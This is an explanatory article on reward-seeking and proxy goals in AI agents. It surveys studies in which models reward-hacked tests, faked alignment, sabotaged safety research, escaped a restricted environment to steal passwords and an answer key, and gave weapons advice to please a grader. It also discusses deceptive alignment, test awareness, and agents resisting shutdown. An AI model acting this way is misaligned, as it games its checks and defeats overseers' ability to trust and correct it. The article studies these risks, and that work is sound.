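| 10 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 13% |
| 70 | 52% |
| 100 | 96% |

An agent that at first sought reward in one attempt out of a million would need about 140 tasks, rather than 70, to seek it in half of its attempts.

This model's weak point is its assumption that only reward-seeking carries over across tasks, since a habit of doing what the user asked does too. If both earned the same reward on every task, adding tasks would not change their ratio. Reward-seeking grows relative to that habit only where the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. So the model predicts reward-seeking where training is varied and the graders make mistakes that an agent can exploit.

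### Goals that went with reward

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term proxy alignment for cases where an agent pursues something that matched its training objective only in training. The standard demonstration, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022, used a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this agent to a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

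Kokotajlo describes a similar experiment with mazes. A small network earned reward for finding cheese, which was always in the top right area. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the top right corner. In training, "get the cheese" and "go to the top right, then get the cheese" earn the same reward, so something about the network must make the longer rule easier to learn. Researchers cannot yet predict which rule a network will learn more easily.

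Developers can remove such a proxy by varying the training. Suppose they put the coin somewhere else in 2% of levels. An agent that always ran to the end would get an average reward of 0.98, compared with 1 for an agent that went to the coin, so training would slowly weaken the habit of running right.

These experiments show that an agent can pursue the wrong goal competently. They are weak evidence about whether a language model would pursue reward, because these agents were small networks with no concept of reward, and the experiments tested only which of two things in the game the networks pursued.

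Kokotajlo suggests that more capable agents might pursue odd proxies for reward or generally useful goals. An agent that learned to use a computer by playing thousands of video games might want to make any visible score go up, and a score counter in its office chat program would distract it from its work. Knowledge and resources help with almost every task, so an agent might come to want them for their own sake. But the goals developers intend are also correlated with reward, and it is not obvious why an agent would learn a stranger proxy instead.

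Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated the chance that a given goal would feature prominently in an imagined advanced agent. He gave reward 50% and proxies or generally useful goals 50%. One colleague gave reward 5% and proxies 80%, and the other gave reward 20% and proxies 50%. The figures can add up to more than 100% because an agent can have several goals. The estimates for reward differed tenfold among people who had worked on the same forecast, which suggests that the evidence in 2025 was poor. All three gave at least an 80% chance that the agent would pursue different goals in different circumstances.

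### Agents that learned to cheat

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developer did not intend, for example by making tests pass without writing code that works. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked what else an agent learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks used to train an earlier Claude model.

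The model learned to cheat, and other misbehaviour increased at the same time. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research, including the code for the study itself. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

Nothing in the coding tasks rewarded sabotage, so neither a wish for reward nor a wish to pass tests explains it well. A better explanation is that the model learned to be the kind of agent that cheats, and such an agent also does other bad things. The researchers tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties 'Reward Hacking' to Broad Misalignment*, this cut the final misbehaviour by roughly 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of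 the time. The two versions of the model therefore cheated about equally often, for the same reward, but behaved very differently elsewhere. This supports Turner's view that training shapes an agent through the computations behind its behaviour, and it is strong evidence against inferring an agent's aims from its reward.

A later experiment at Anthropic produced something closer to a reward-seeking agent. Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's training tasks that they knew agents could cheat on. They then tested it in simulated computer networks, where it broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other organizations' systems to get the answer key for its test. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and gave advice on building biological weapons when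 it thought a grader wanted this. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack.

Its written reasoning showed a strong wish to satisfy the grader. When there was no clear grader, it behaved well, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the current task. They conclude that it seeks reward on the task in front of it.

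Both models learned to cheat, but only the one in the 2025 study sabotaged research. The reason is unclear, because the models, the tasks and the way they learned to cheat were all different. Good behaviour without a grader is weak evidence that a model has no further aims, because an agent with a hidden aim might behave well in the same tests. The 80 tasks were chosen deliberately, so the experiment shows what cheating in training can do, but not how often it happens in ordinary training, where developers try to remove such tasks.

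Anthropic wrote in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

### Changing what an agent believes about its grader

Cheating is different from reward-seeking. In a shorter account of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests without considering how anyone will score it. A model that does consider its score may behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

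Researchers changed what models believed and watched whether behaviour followed, much as the pay-ratio rule showed what some managers wanted by changing how boards paid them. They made two copies of a model and trained one further on invented news articles, papers and textbooks in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leaders want honesty. They trained the other on documents describing the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, which they needed to finish a task. A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when it believes the leaders want the task finished at any cost, while one that follows the grader should break it more often when it believes the grader rewards that.

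Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points during its capabilities training, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They found a similar but less regular trend in coding style when they varied whether the grader or somebody else preferred a certain way of writing a loop. Over the training run, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference, while its choices between two other authorities, such as the user and the company's leaders, changed comparatively little. In another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat and 33 points for the ordinary version.

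This is the best evidence so far that training can increase reward-seeking, because it shows behaviour changing with beliefs about the grader. If the agent had been trying only to finish tasks, both copies would have broken the promise about equally often. The main limitation is that the public never used these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. Reading the documents also made both copies of the early version break promises less often, probably because so much of the text was about honesty.

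The increase also fits the toy model, in which varied training favours reward-seeking. But many things besides variety changed in o3's training, so the experiment cannot confirm that variety caused the increase.

### Reward as an end or a means

An agent that wants something other than reward may also do what the grader rewards, to keep its developers from changing it. Hubinger and colleagues used the term "deceptive alignment" for an extreme form of this, in which a model behaves perfectly in training and very differently in use. Højmark and colleagues say their method does not distinguish such an agent from one that wants reward for its own sake, since both do what they believe the grader rewards.

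Some researchers who saw o3's reasoning concluded that the model only wanted reward on the current task, which they found less worrying. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* includes a comment replying that "we can't tell what it is". Asking the model or testing its honesty does not settle the question, because nearly any interaction leads it to reason at length about what the test is really for.

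Models' written reasoning is an incomplete guide to whether they seek reward. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 reasoned openly about its grader in 30–32% of cases but acted to please the grader in 39–42%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale, often one that treated the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. If rationales of that kind were accurate, the models were trying to solve the task and misjudged what counted as a solution.

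A model may decline to cheat for reasons other than honesty. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Google model of that name rejecting a trick because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." This could reflect a wish to be honest, a wish to look honest, or imitation of AI characters in stories. He also notes that the model is much more aware of tests than earlier Google models. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

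### When does pursuing a proxy do harm?

An agent that pursues the wrong goal doesn't necessarily do damage. The CoinRun agent only misses some coins. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a definition, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, of when a proxy could mislead an agent. Two reward functions are "hackable" if switching from one available policy to another can raise the expected total of one and lower that of the other. Reward for the coin and reward for reaching the end of the level are not hackable while the coin is always at the end, but they become hackable once it can be elsewhere. The definition is strict because one harmful switch is enough, and it doesn't measure how much harm to expect.

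The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when pursuing a proxy makes things worse. He uses a model from Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which several features of the world are good, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an optimizer keeps raising such a proxy towards its maximum, it eventually drives every feature that the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level. As long as one of those features is above that level, the optimizer can raise the proxy further by moving resources from it to a feature that counts.

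Neth's example has two features, x and y, and the true value of an outcome is x + y. The limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. Suppose x is how well an agent's code works, y is how readable it is, and the agent cares only about x. It starts at x = 2 and y = 2.

| Working code (x) | Readable code (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
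| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the agent has spare resources, so it improves the code without making it less readable. Once it has used them up, at a true value of 6, it can improve x only by reducing readability, y, and each small gain in x causes a large loss in y. The best possible result, with about 3.32 of each, has a true value of 6.64.

The agent still ends slightly above where it began. If it had started with three of each, worth 6, the same pursuit would have left things worse. According to Neth, pursuing the proxy falls short of the best result if that result needs some of what the proxy leaves out. It does worse than leaving things alone if losing all there is now of some neglected feature would outweigh any possible gain elsewhere. He thinks the second condition is plausible for the world as it is, because it already contains a reasonable balance of many good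 things.

The lowest level y can reach also matters. If readability could fall to −3, the agent would finish with a true value of only about 1.3. A developer who rejects code below some standard of readability sets a floor, which limits the damage without correcting the agent's aim. The model that attacked other companies to get an answer key had no such floor on the things its grader ignored.

Neth's results describe the eventual outcome but not how soon it arrives. Pursuing a proxy may improve things for a long time, then turn harmful because conditions change, as drilling did for the oil companies when prices fell. He suspects AI makes the problem worse, because developers optimize their systems hard and may deploy them worldwide.

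Neth considers changing the proxy whenever it starts to fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that one version of this reaches the best result, but it requires measuring how much every feature matters, and developers use proxies because they can't do that. A more modest plan is to let the agent pursue the proxy and stop it when the true value starts to fall. In the example, a developer who could see only whether the true value was rising or falling would stop the agent at about 6. Neth notes that this plan assumes the agent will let people switch it off. An agent that wants reward only as a means to something else has a reason to resist, and may try to make the results look good so that nobody wants to stop it.
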